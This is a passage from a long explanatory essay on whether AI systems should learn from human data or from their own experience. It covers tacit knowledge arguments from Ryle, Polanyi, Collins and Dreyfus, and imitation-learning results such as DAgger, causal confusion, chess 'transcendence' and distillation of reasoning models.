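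This is a strong argument against the idea that infants learn by behaviour cloning, which requires a record of the demonstrator's actions. But it doesn't apply to language models, because a text records exactly which tokens its author chose, so a model can copy a sentence directly, whereas a child has to work out how to say it by trial and error. A child who babbles until the sound matches a parent's is learning from experience, but with a human standard of success, much like the dog in Silver and Sutton's footnote.

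Patel's example for older learners came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. As Patel recounts Henrich's view, nobody could work out alone how to live by hunting seals in the Arctic, because making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone each take many steps. Young people have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes of their own. Over generations, people find and preserve methods that no individual could have reasoned out.

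Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but considered it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. Earlier, Patel had argued that no animal can go to the moon, so anyone trying to replicate intelligence should study what makes people special. Sutton answered that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

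In Henrich's account, somebody had to find out by trying which ways of preparing a seal were safe, so the knowledge began in experience, as Sutton would expect. But almost everyone who has it got it from other people, and a learner who refused to copy them would have to repeat centuries of sometimes fatal experiments. Sutton argues that although each child has to learn about the world afresh, developers could copy a digital agent that had already done so. He expects copying agents to save far more effort than learning from people, but the first agent would still have to discover everything for itself.

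### Two companies built on experience

Silver left DeepMind at the start of 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that by September it had recruited four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* describes its aim as building agents that improve without depending on human data. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and compares systems that teach themselves to a renewable source. Sutskever also compared human data to fossil fuel, in saying that it was running low.

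The company's aim goes further than that of the 2025 essay, which was to combine discovery with the breadth models had gained from human text. An agent without that text would face the same problem as Karpathy's Universe project, which failed because random actions almost never earned a reward. Ineffable will therefore need environments in which a beginner can succeed at something, or agents that learn a lot before they succeed at anything. It hasn't said publicly how it will do this. Press coverage up to early October 2026 mentions money, staff and a computing agreement with Google Cloud, but no research results.

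Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They start from the "big world" hypothesis, which Javed set out in a talk summarised by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023). The hypothesis is that, for many problems, the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent couldn't store the best policy even with infinite data. It has to approximate, and an approximation that works well in one place or time works badly in another. If a forecaster in Edmonton could remember only one number, the average temperature for the year would be wrong by more than ten degrees in January and July, while a number updated every day would usually be close.

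A larger network could remember more, but this may not remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) considers an agent that is part of its environment, so the world is always bigger than the agent, whatever its capacity. The hypothesis is a good argument for continuing to learn, but it offers little guidance on where an agent should begin. It also leaves open how much an agent must adapt by changing its weights, since a language model can already adjust to a user through the text in its context.

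Sutton and Javed use the same hypothesis to reject synthetic data, which Sutton called "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that any program that generates data describes a small, simplified world, which leaves out the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of the people around it. Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone on synthetic data to navigate by echolocation, as bats do, experts would first have to work out what data to generate. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulation.

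That objection is convincing for drones but weak for mathematics, because a proof checker can sort good data from bad without an expert or any simplification.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that the lab wants agents to learn without storing or replaying old data. Sutton had outlined a design in *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Every part of the agent would keep learning, and each weight would have its own step size, which sets how far it moves at each update. The agent would also set tasks for itself. For example, a robot might learn to recognise an open door, practise opening doors, learn what usually happens next, and use that knowledge in its plans.

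The design is meant to address a weakness that Sutton admits in his own field. He told Patel that researchers have very few automatic methods for making learning transfer well from one situation to another, and that training a network on something new often destroys what it learned before. An agent that learns throughout its life would face both problems constantly.

*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes Oak Lab's first research post, which tests an algorithm called NetworkIDBD against stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The algorithm's name resembles that of IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992 that learns a separate step size for each weight. Better step sizes could make lifelong learning more practical, but testing a training algorithm falls far short of demonstrating an agent that acquires advanced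 abilities through experience alone.

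## The view that some knowledge cannot be written down

Silver and Sutton worry mostly about knowledge that nobody has yet. Decades before language models existed, Gilbert Ryle, Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus raised a different problem. They held, in different ways, that skill is more than knowing a set of statements. If so, a machine could read every book and manual and still lack much of what an ordinary cyclist or chess player knows.

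### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only if the person also considers some proposition, a statement that can be true or false. According to that doctrine, good chess players play well because they consult true statements about chess and apply them.

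Ryle replied that considering a statement is itself something people do well or badly. A player who knows a hundred maxims still has to pick the one that fits the position. If picking well means first considering another statement, the player has to pick that one well too, and never gets to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs this regress from three assumptions:

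- Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact.
- Using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating the fact.

Contemplating is also an action, so together these assumptions imply that every action requires infinitely many others before it. People can act, so at least one assumption is false. Ryle rejected the assumption that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact.

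He also adapted a story by Lewis Carroll. In his version, a student accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still doesn't see it. More premises won't help, because the student lacks the ability to infer. Similarly, even a complete rulebook for Achi is useless to a program that can't already apply rules. A language model gets that ability from training, before it is given the rules.

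For half a century most philosophers sided with Ryle. Then Stanley and Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They answered Ryle's regress argument by restricting its first assumption to intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. They said the regress never starts, because contemplating a fact needn't be intentional. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it.

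Stanley and Williamson hold that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. One objection is that someone can watch a swimmer, hear an instructor say "that is a way you could swim too", believe it, and still drown. Stanley and Williamson therefore require Hannah to know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation", or roughly, in a form she can act on. Critics suspect that this requirement reintroduces ability under another name, and Glick's *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) argues that it doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* raises Ryle's point again, since a person has to grasp the fact under the correct mode and can do that well or badly too.

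This dispute matters less for machines than one might expect. Both sides agree that the person at the poolside still lacks something after hearing the instructor's sentence, but they disagree about whether to call it knowledge of a fact. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical modes precise by comparing them to computer programs, which break a task into steps that the system can already carry out. A program is a text, however, and a machine that can run it, unlike a swimmer given instructions, gains the ability as soon as someone installs it.

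### What a cyclist cannot tell

Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. He summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, for example, but can't say how they do it.

His bicycle example is more exact. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and the resulting turn holds the bicycle up. In a simplified model, a rider leaning at an angle $\theta$ and travelling at speed $v$ stays balanced on a curve of radius $r$ when

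$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed the turn has to be four times as sharp, with a radius of about 7 metres. Cyclists behave roughly as the formula requires, although hardly any of them know it. A beginner who memorises it will still fall off, because nobody can measure the angle and do the calculation in time.

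That is true of people, but a computer with a tilt sensor can do the calculation hundreds of times a second. A rule that is useless to a human learner may therefore be all a machine needs for this part of the task.

### A laser that nobody built from the published descriptions

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in working laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. At such pressures, the electric discharge that powers a laser usually collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this in 1968 by using very short pulses, and kept the device secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment was modest, costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

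In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five laboratories in North America. No laboratory had succeeded from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. Those that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. One visit was often not enough, and the visitors had to go back or telephone when their own laser failed.

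Contact mattered partly because the builders didn't know which details counted. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one such detail. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the upper electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so a physicist working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. This made the lead so long that its inductance, or opposition to sudden changes in current, stopped the laser working. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. A visitor could copy this arrangement even if nobody understood why it worked.

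Contact with other laboratories could also have shown builders which precautions to ignore. One laboratory with a working laser handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to meet that standard and found it impossible. Yet a British group had built a working laser with electrodes roughly shaped using templates and a file, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

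Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. He concluded that the laboratories were passing on a skill, and that someone who lacked the skill couldn't relay it like a message.

Ordinary secrecy explains some of this. One physicist admitted to telling visitors the truth but "not the whole truth", and a member of the Canadian laboratory said its articles proved that the work had been done but didn't enable anyone else to do it. Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field probably suited his thesis unusually well. He also mentioned a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned its authors, then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins published, nobody knew whether the American laser would work.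 His study is good evidence that the articles of the time weren't enough, but it doesn't rule out that a better article could be.

### Three reasons why knowledge goes unstated

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they keep it secret, assume everyone has it, or don't realise it matters. The position of the capacitor is an example. People may write such knowledge down later, as physicists did once they understood the inductance. A photograph could have shown the capacitor's position earlier, whether or not the photographer thought it important.

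But a photograph also shows irrelevant details, such as the colour of the bench. To find out which features matter, a learner has to compare many working lasers with many that failed, or build some and change one thing at a time. A machine that can run experiments could use the second method, with a working laser as its reward. Collins and Thorne add that there will always be relational knowledge, because scientists in a growing field develop new unwritten tricks while they write down the old ones.

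Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans give the example of the skill scientists need to build or handle their equipment. Collins thinks somatic knowledge goes unstated because of the limits of human brains and bodies. He suggests that people cycling on an asteroid with hardly any gravity would fall slowly enough to balance by following Polanyi's rule. On this view, machines could in principle acquire somatic knowledge. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used RL to train a simulated cyclist to balance and ride towards a goal. Learning from recordings of people is less direct, because a video shows a rider's movements but not the forces the rider feels, and a robot's body would need different movements anyway.

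Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in it. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding through traffic also takes collective knowledge, because the rider has to know what a driver's glance or hesitation means in that city. These conventions vary by place and keep changing, so a written list of them would never be complete. Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest kind for machines to acquire.

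RL on automatic checks does little to teach collective knowledge, because no program can reliably tell whether a remark was tactless. A system could learn from people's reactions, but its mistakes would affect real people. Text looks more promising, because knowing how to use a language is itself collective knowledge, and language models have acquired a great deal of it from writing alone. They have less to learn from where a group's conventions exist mainly in speech, gesture and shared work, unless someone records them.

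### Expertise without rules

Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, used the idea of unstated skill to criticise AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he attacked the assumption, then common among researchers, that intelligent behaviour consists of following rules, even if unconsciously. His argument resembles Ryle's. A rule doesn't specify when to apply it, so a program needs further rules for that, and more rules for applying those. He thought people avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and upbringing already make some features of a situation stand out as relevant.

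With his brother Stuart, an engineer, he later described how adults acquire a skill in five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver follows a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things the instructor can't easily define, such as the sound of the engine. Competent drivers choose a goal and a plan. Proficient drivers see at once that they are taking a bend too fast but still have to decide what to do, while experts lift their foot from the accelerator as soon as they see the problem. In the brothers' view, experts respond to resemblances with thousands of earlier situations rather than applying the novice's rules faster, and explicit rules remain useful to them mainly when something unfamiliar happens.

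They tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, which suggests he wasn't calculating many moves ahead. The result doesn't rule out fast unconscious processing, and the brothers reported results for only one player.

The account predicted that expert systems, programs built from experts' stated rules, would become competent but not match the experts themselves. It also predicted that hand-written rules would never capture everyday common sense. Both predictions held up fairly well. Chess is harder to reconcile with the account, because a machine can evidently match experts without working as they do. The machine that beat Kasparov won by search, with nothing like an expert's intuition.

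Neural networks were closer to the brothers' view, since they respond to a new case by its resemblance to past examples and need no stated rules. In 1988 the brothers welcomed them for that reason, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a body and needs much like a person's. Where language is concerned, language models are strong evidence against that doubt, because they usually interpret an unfamiliar sentence as its writer intended, despite having no body or needs.

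### Why unstated does not mean unlearnable

All of these arguments concern what people can say, but a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. In 2014 the economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that people understand only tacitly. Such tasks are hard to automate because a programmer can't write rules that nobody knows. Autor saw machine learning as one way around the problem but was unsure how far it would go. His examples included identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph, and programs now do both, though nobody has written down the rules.

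A machine can learn from people's answers what they can't put into words, as image recognition shows. The ImageNet competition supplied about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with what was in it. The people who labelled them didn't explain how they recognised a leopard, for example. In 2012 a neural network trained on these labelled photographs left the right label out of its five best guesses for only 15% of new photographs, against 26% for the runner-up.

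Grammar works the same way. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and wince at "an old little lovely house", though few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. The linguist Noam Chomsky called such knowledge tacit because it guides what speakers say even if they can't put it into words. Ordinary sentences contain plenty of evidence of grammatical rules. There is fairly robust evidence that language models represent such rules, according to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025).

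In a 2021 essay on "Polanyi's revenge", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained that researchers had taken this lesson too far. They now made machines learn from data even when people could simply tell the machines what they needed to know, he wrote.

So whether an expert can explain a skill matters less than whether the skill leaves a trace in the data. Suppose that half the physicists who build a laser from a certain diagram happen to use a short lead, and that only their lasers work. If their reports include the diagram and the result but not the length of the lead, then the best possible prediction for a new laser is

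$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{diagram}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The learner would improve if each report included a photograph, or if it could build its own lasers, but a million more reports of the same kind wouldn't help. Machines can therefore sometimes learn what a body of text leaves out.

Language models may even be able to state what experts can't. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a method in which a language model studies experts' decisions in different contexts and writes out the knowledge behind them for novices to use. But many different rules can fit the same decisions. W. V. Quine raised this objection against Chomsky in 1970, asking how anyone could know which of several equally accurate grammars a speaker was really using. A novice may not need to know which rule the expert follows until two rules that agree on every recorded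 case disagree on a new one.

### Whether language models have tacit knowledge

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. By his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour that the rule describes, even though nobody could read the rule off by inspecting the system. A system that had memorised each case separately wouldn't qualify. This gives Budding an answer to Quine, because researchers can intervene on the mechanism and see what changes.

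Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet his conditions, because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to have similar representations. Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found where a language model stored certain facts and edited them. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it also wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one memorised sentence wouldn't have had that effect. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. It is also evidence about how a model stores knowledge. Anyone can state where the Eiffel Tower is, so grammar is a better example of models having knowledge that people can't put into words.

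Collins still doubts that machines can acquire collective knowledge. He argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2025) that learning from the internet can't replace growing up among people, and that this is why models present fabrications as fluently as facts. He and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, apply the argument to research in a joint paper. Collins had once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves, and they declined to follow it up. Collins and Thorne attribute such decisions to judgement that scientists acquire largely by talking within small groups of experts, where language models aren't present.

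However, the physicists' reasons weaken the example. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had accomplished little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. A model with access to the literature could check most of this. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar criteria from text, but they object that such statistics would also exclude every radical new idea. The physicists ran the same risk, and two of them mentioned it.

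Collins and Thorne also gave 20 language models a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle in April 2025. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car, and the host opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. Every model recommended switching. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

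The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human answers they received, including a bare "yes" and a bare "no". The people who gave those two answers may have missed the point, just as the models did. The comparison also used models from early 2025.

Collins and Thorne expect later models to solve the puzzle because people will have discussed it in print by then. They think this is why models succeed at an older variant with glass doors on the boxes. Collins also tried his own variant, with opaque doors but droppings left by the goats on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that they don't know how. If nobody had published that version, the model had applied what it learned from text to a situation the text didn't describe. Unpublished puzzles, given to people and current models with the same instructions, would be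 a better test than the apocalypse version, which is now in print.

Models may eventually be able to learn from speech too. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model learning from conversations in a community of physicists, much as Collins did for 45 years. They doubt that listening would be enough, because Collins still lacked the general training in physics that his subjects had received before they specialised. They think a model would likewise need a broad apprenticeship before it listened to specialists.

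## Whether a learner can surpass the people it imitates

Even when a skill leaves a trace in the data, a system that copies it may end up worse than the people it learned from, because its own small mistakes lead it into situations they never faced. It may also end up better, because it learns from many people at once and some of their mistakes cancel out.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that behaviour cloning produces a driving program that picks the wrong action 1% of the time. Its training data show careful drivers in the middle of their lane, so assume that after one mistake it never finds its way back. It is then off course at step $t$ if it has made at least one mistake by that point, which has a probability of $1 - 0.99^t$. Over a drive of 100 steps, the expected number of steps off course is

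$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If the program could recover at once, only the mistakes themselves would count, and the expected number would be 1.

Longer tasks make this much worse. With an error rate of 0.1%, the program spends about 5 steps off course in a drive of 100 steps and about 19 in a drive of 200. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

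$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is the total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator and $T$ is the number of steps. The learner's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is measured only in situations the demonstrator encountered.

This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. One mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. By Kääriäinen's formula, a 1% error rate leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

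Language models have the same mismatch, since they learn to continue text that people wrote and then have to continue their own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued from this kind of calculation that long answers must go wrong. The argument assumes that a model can't recover from a wrong token. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a school mathematics competition and solved most of the problems. If it could never recover, solving even half of them would require it to get no more than about one token in 17,000 wrong. More likely, many of its mistakes were harmless or it corrected them, as its written reasoning often shows it doing.

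### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

A demonstrator could teach recovery by showing it, but nobody knows in advance which mistakes a particular learner will make. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), finds out by letting the learner act:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner does the task itself, and the program records every situation it gets into.
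3. The demonstrator says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps whichever learner does best on a separate test.

In an optional variant, the demonstrator takes control part of the time in early rounds, so that the learner's mistakes don't fill the dataset with situations a better learner would never reach.

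With enough rounds, the guarantee becomes, apart from a small constant,

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The error rate $\varepsilon$ now covers the situations the learner gets into, so DAgger needs the learner's own actions. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A good driver can usually correct a small swerve within a few steps, so $u$ stays small and the added penalty grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

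Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person steered, and a simple program learned to map a tiny version of the screen image to a steering angle. With ordinary behaviour cloning, more laps of data didn't reduce falls, because the person's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of about one lap each, and it never fell after 15.

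In a version of Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from its data. The player trained with DAgger got stuck in the same places during early rounds, but the demonstrator then supplied the correct moves for those positions, and the player learned to get out.

DAgger combines experience with human data, since the learner's actions determine which questions come up and a person answers them. But keeping someone available to answer is expensive. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead collected corrections from developers at Tencent Cloud during their ordinary work. A model suggested code, and the system waited until the developer had finished with that part of the file. It then took the code the developer had left there, had another model trim it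 to a suitable length, and trained the first model on the result as the answer it should have given.

By their own measurements, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. This is a substantial gain, though acceptance doesn't prove that the code was correct. The model was also trained to produce the developers' finished code, not to compare it with the rejected suggestion, so some of the gain may have come from having more code of the kind these developers write.

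### When demonstrations are enough

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than that bound suggests. The older analysis treats the error rate per step as fixed. But longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so if the learner uses the same policy at every step, its error rate per step should fall as demonstrations get longer.

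Foster, Block and Misra therefore looked at whole episodes. Leaving out constants, they found that the learner's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose between. The length of the task isn't in the formula, so if an episode can earn at most 1 point, for winning, longer episodes don't need more demonstrations. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, which is as good as DAgger's guarantee. They also proved that asking the demonstrator further questions can't improve on this in general without more assumptions about the policies.

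The result requires the learner to train with the logarithmic loss, as language models do. In this simple form, it also requires that the demonstrator always do the same thing in the same situation and that the learner be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Infinite sets of policies, such as neural networks, need another measure of complexity in place of $|\Pi|$.

The two game experiments may have turned out as they did because the last condition failed. The program steering the kart could only add up weighted pixel colours, and a person probably doesn't steer that way. Mario's demonstrator could see the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the screen. Neither learner could have copied its demonstrator perfectly from any number of demonstrations, so recovering from mistakes mattered a great deal. DAgger is less necessary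 for a large network that has the same information as its demonstrator.

### Copying the wrong cause

A learner can also match the recordings well and still learn the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on.

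Suppose a recorded drive lasts 100 steps, the driver brakes for 20 steps in a row, and the brake light turns on and off one step after the driver starts and stops braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first step of braking and the first step after braking ends, so it matches the driver 98% of the time. But a program that drove by this rule would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

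A learner can therefore do worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two programs in a realistic driving simulator, one of which also saw the car's recent path. That program predicted the demonstrator's actions better on recordings it hadn't trained on, but it drove only about half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, though the number of collisions varied widely. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they added a small symbol for the previous action to the screen. A developer who judged these programs only by how well they predicted the demonstrator would have chosen the worse one.

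More demonstrations helped in some tests and not in others. The proposed remedy was to train a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset held the real causes of the demonstrator's actions. The program could ask the demonstrator about situations where the candidate subsets led to different actions, or it could try acting on those subsets and compare the rewards. Both methods needed information beyond the original recordings.

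The problem is harder if the cause isn't in the recordings, for instance if the driver saw a hazard that the camera missed. Ortega and colleagues analysed this case in 2021, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes it from practical work that assumes the cause is somewhere in the input. A language model can also face a hidden cause. People who write down a confident diagnosis have usually examined the patient. A model that writes one as a guess may then continue as if someone had examined the patient, because in its training text someone usually had.

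### How a copy can beat its sources

A model that accurately imitates many fallible people can do better than any of them. Suppose that in some chess position, the players in the data choose the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. A model that picks moves with exactly these probabilities is also right 40% of the time. If it always picks the most likely move instead, it is right every time in that position.

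Language models have a setting called temperature that moves between these two ways of choosing. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of a move becomes

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The right move's probability stays at 40% at a temperature of 1, but rises to 57% at 0.5 and 99.7% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the most common move beats the scattered mistakes.

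Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that the vote is necessary in a simple setting where every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. Without it, the copy's expected score is the average of the players' scores, so at least one player does as well or better. They then trained three language models on text records of online chess games from a database of about a billion. The first model's training data included only games by players rated below 1000, the second's below 1300, and the third's below 1500. The training data did not include the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

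At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500. The estimate for the model trained on players rated below 1000 was closer to 1450, a rating at which it would be expected to score about 93% against an opponent rated 1000. But the model trained on players rated below 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's training data weren't varied enough. In positions common enough to measure, stronger players chose more similar moves, which leaves fewer scattered mistakes to remove. They write that a player rated 1000 can pass for a noisy 1500 player, but a 1500 player isn't a noisy 2000 player. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because their measure of variety covered mainly openings and endgames. Most positions in between occur only once.

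The pattern of improvement also fits the voting explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. A weak player often does reasonably well until one blunder, and the vote removes blunders that other players wouldn't make. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that this is not evidence that the models can find solutions a human expert couldn't. The ratings are also modest, since the site that supplied the games starts new players at 1500. Nothing in the experiment supports Sutskever's further conjecture that a model could extrapolate to a person wiser than anyone in its data.

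A vote doesn't help when most people share a misconception, but people tend to write about what they know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can take advantage of this tendency. They invented a world of people, places and other entities, and simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about it. Then they trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

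When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong votes were scattered over many possible answers. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate. This requires experts to write more often than others about the questions they get right, as lawyers do about law, so it could fail on a topic where the people who write the most are the least informed.

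Abreu and colleagues also tested models on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a composer was born and another which river runs through that town, but neither knows which river runs through the composer's birthplace. A larger model trained on the separate facts, along with examples of combining facts from a single field, got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers are common. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. That is still well below the models' near-perfect scores on the separate facts, but none of the experts who supplied the data knew these answers.

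All of these gains come from information the group already had collectively. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery, in which a model would find an ability that isn't in the sources, even in pieces.

### What copying a stronger model transfers

The demonstrator can also be another model. In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the models were hardly better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Imitation worked better when the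 training examples closely resembled the test, and starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding examples.

Copying reasoning has worked much better. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of which included long written reasoning. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by RL instead.

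The two results don't conflict, because the newer copies had better base models and far more examples of the skill they were tested on. They may also have had less to learn. In another 2025 experiment, Dacheng Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on long reasoning that ended in wrong answers, and it scored only 3.2% lower than one trained on correct reasoning. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered the score much more. This suggests that the copies mostly learned how to organise a long solution, by trying an approach, checking it and going back, and already had much of the mathematics from pretraining.

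A model that trains on another's transcripts still has the driving program's problem, because it sees the situations its teacher got into and not its own. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers, fixes this in much the same way as DAgger. The teacher assigns a probability to every token, and training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}) - \log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

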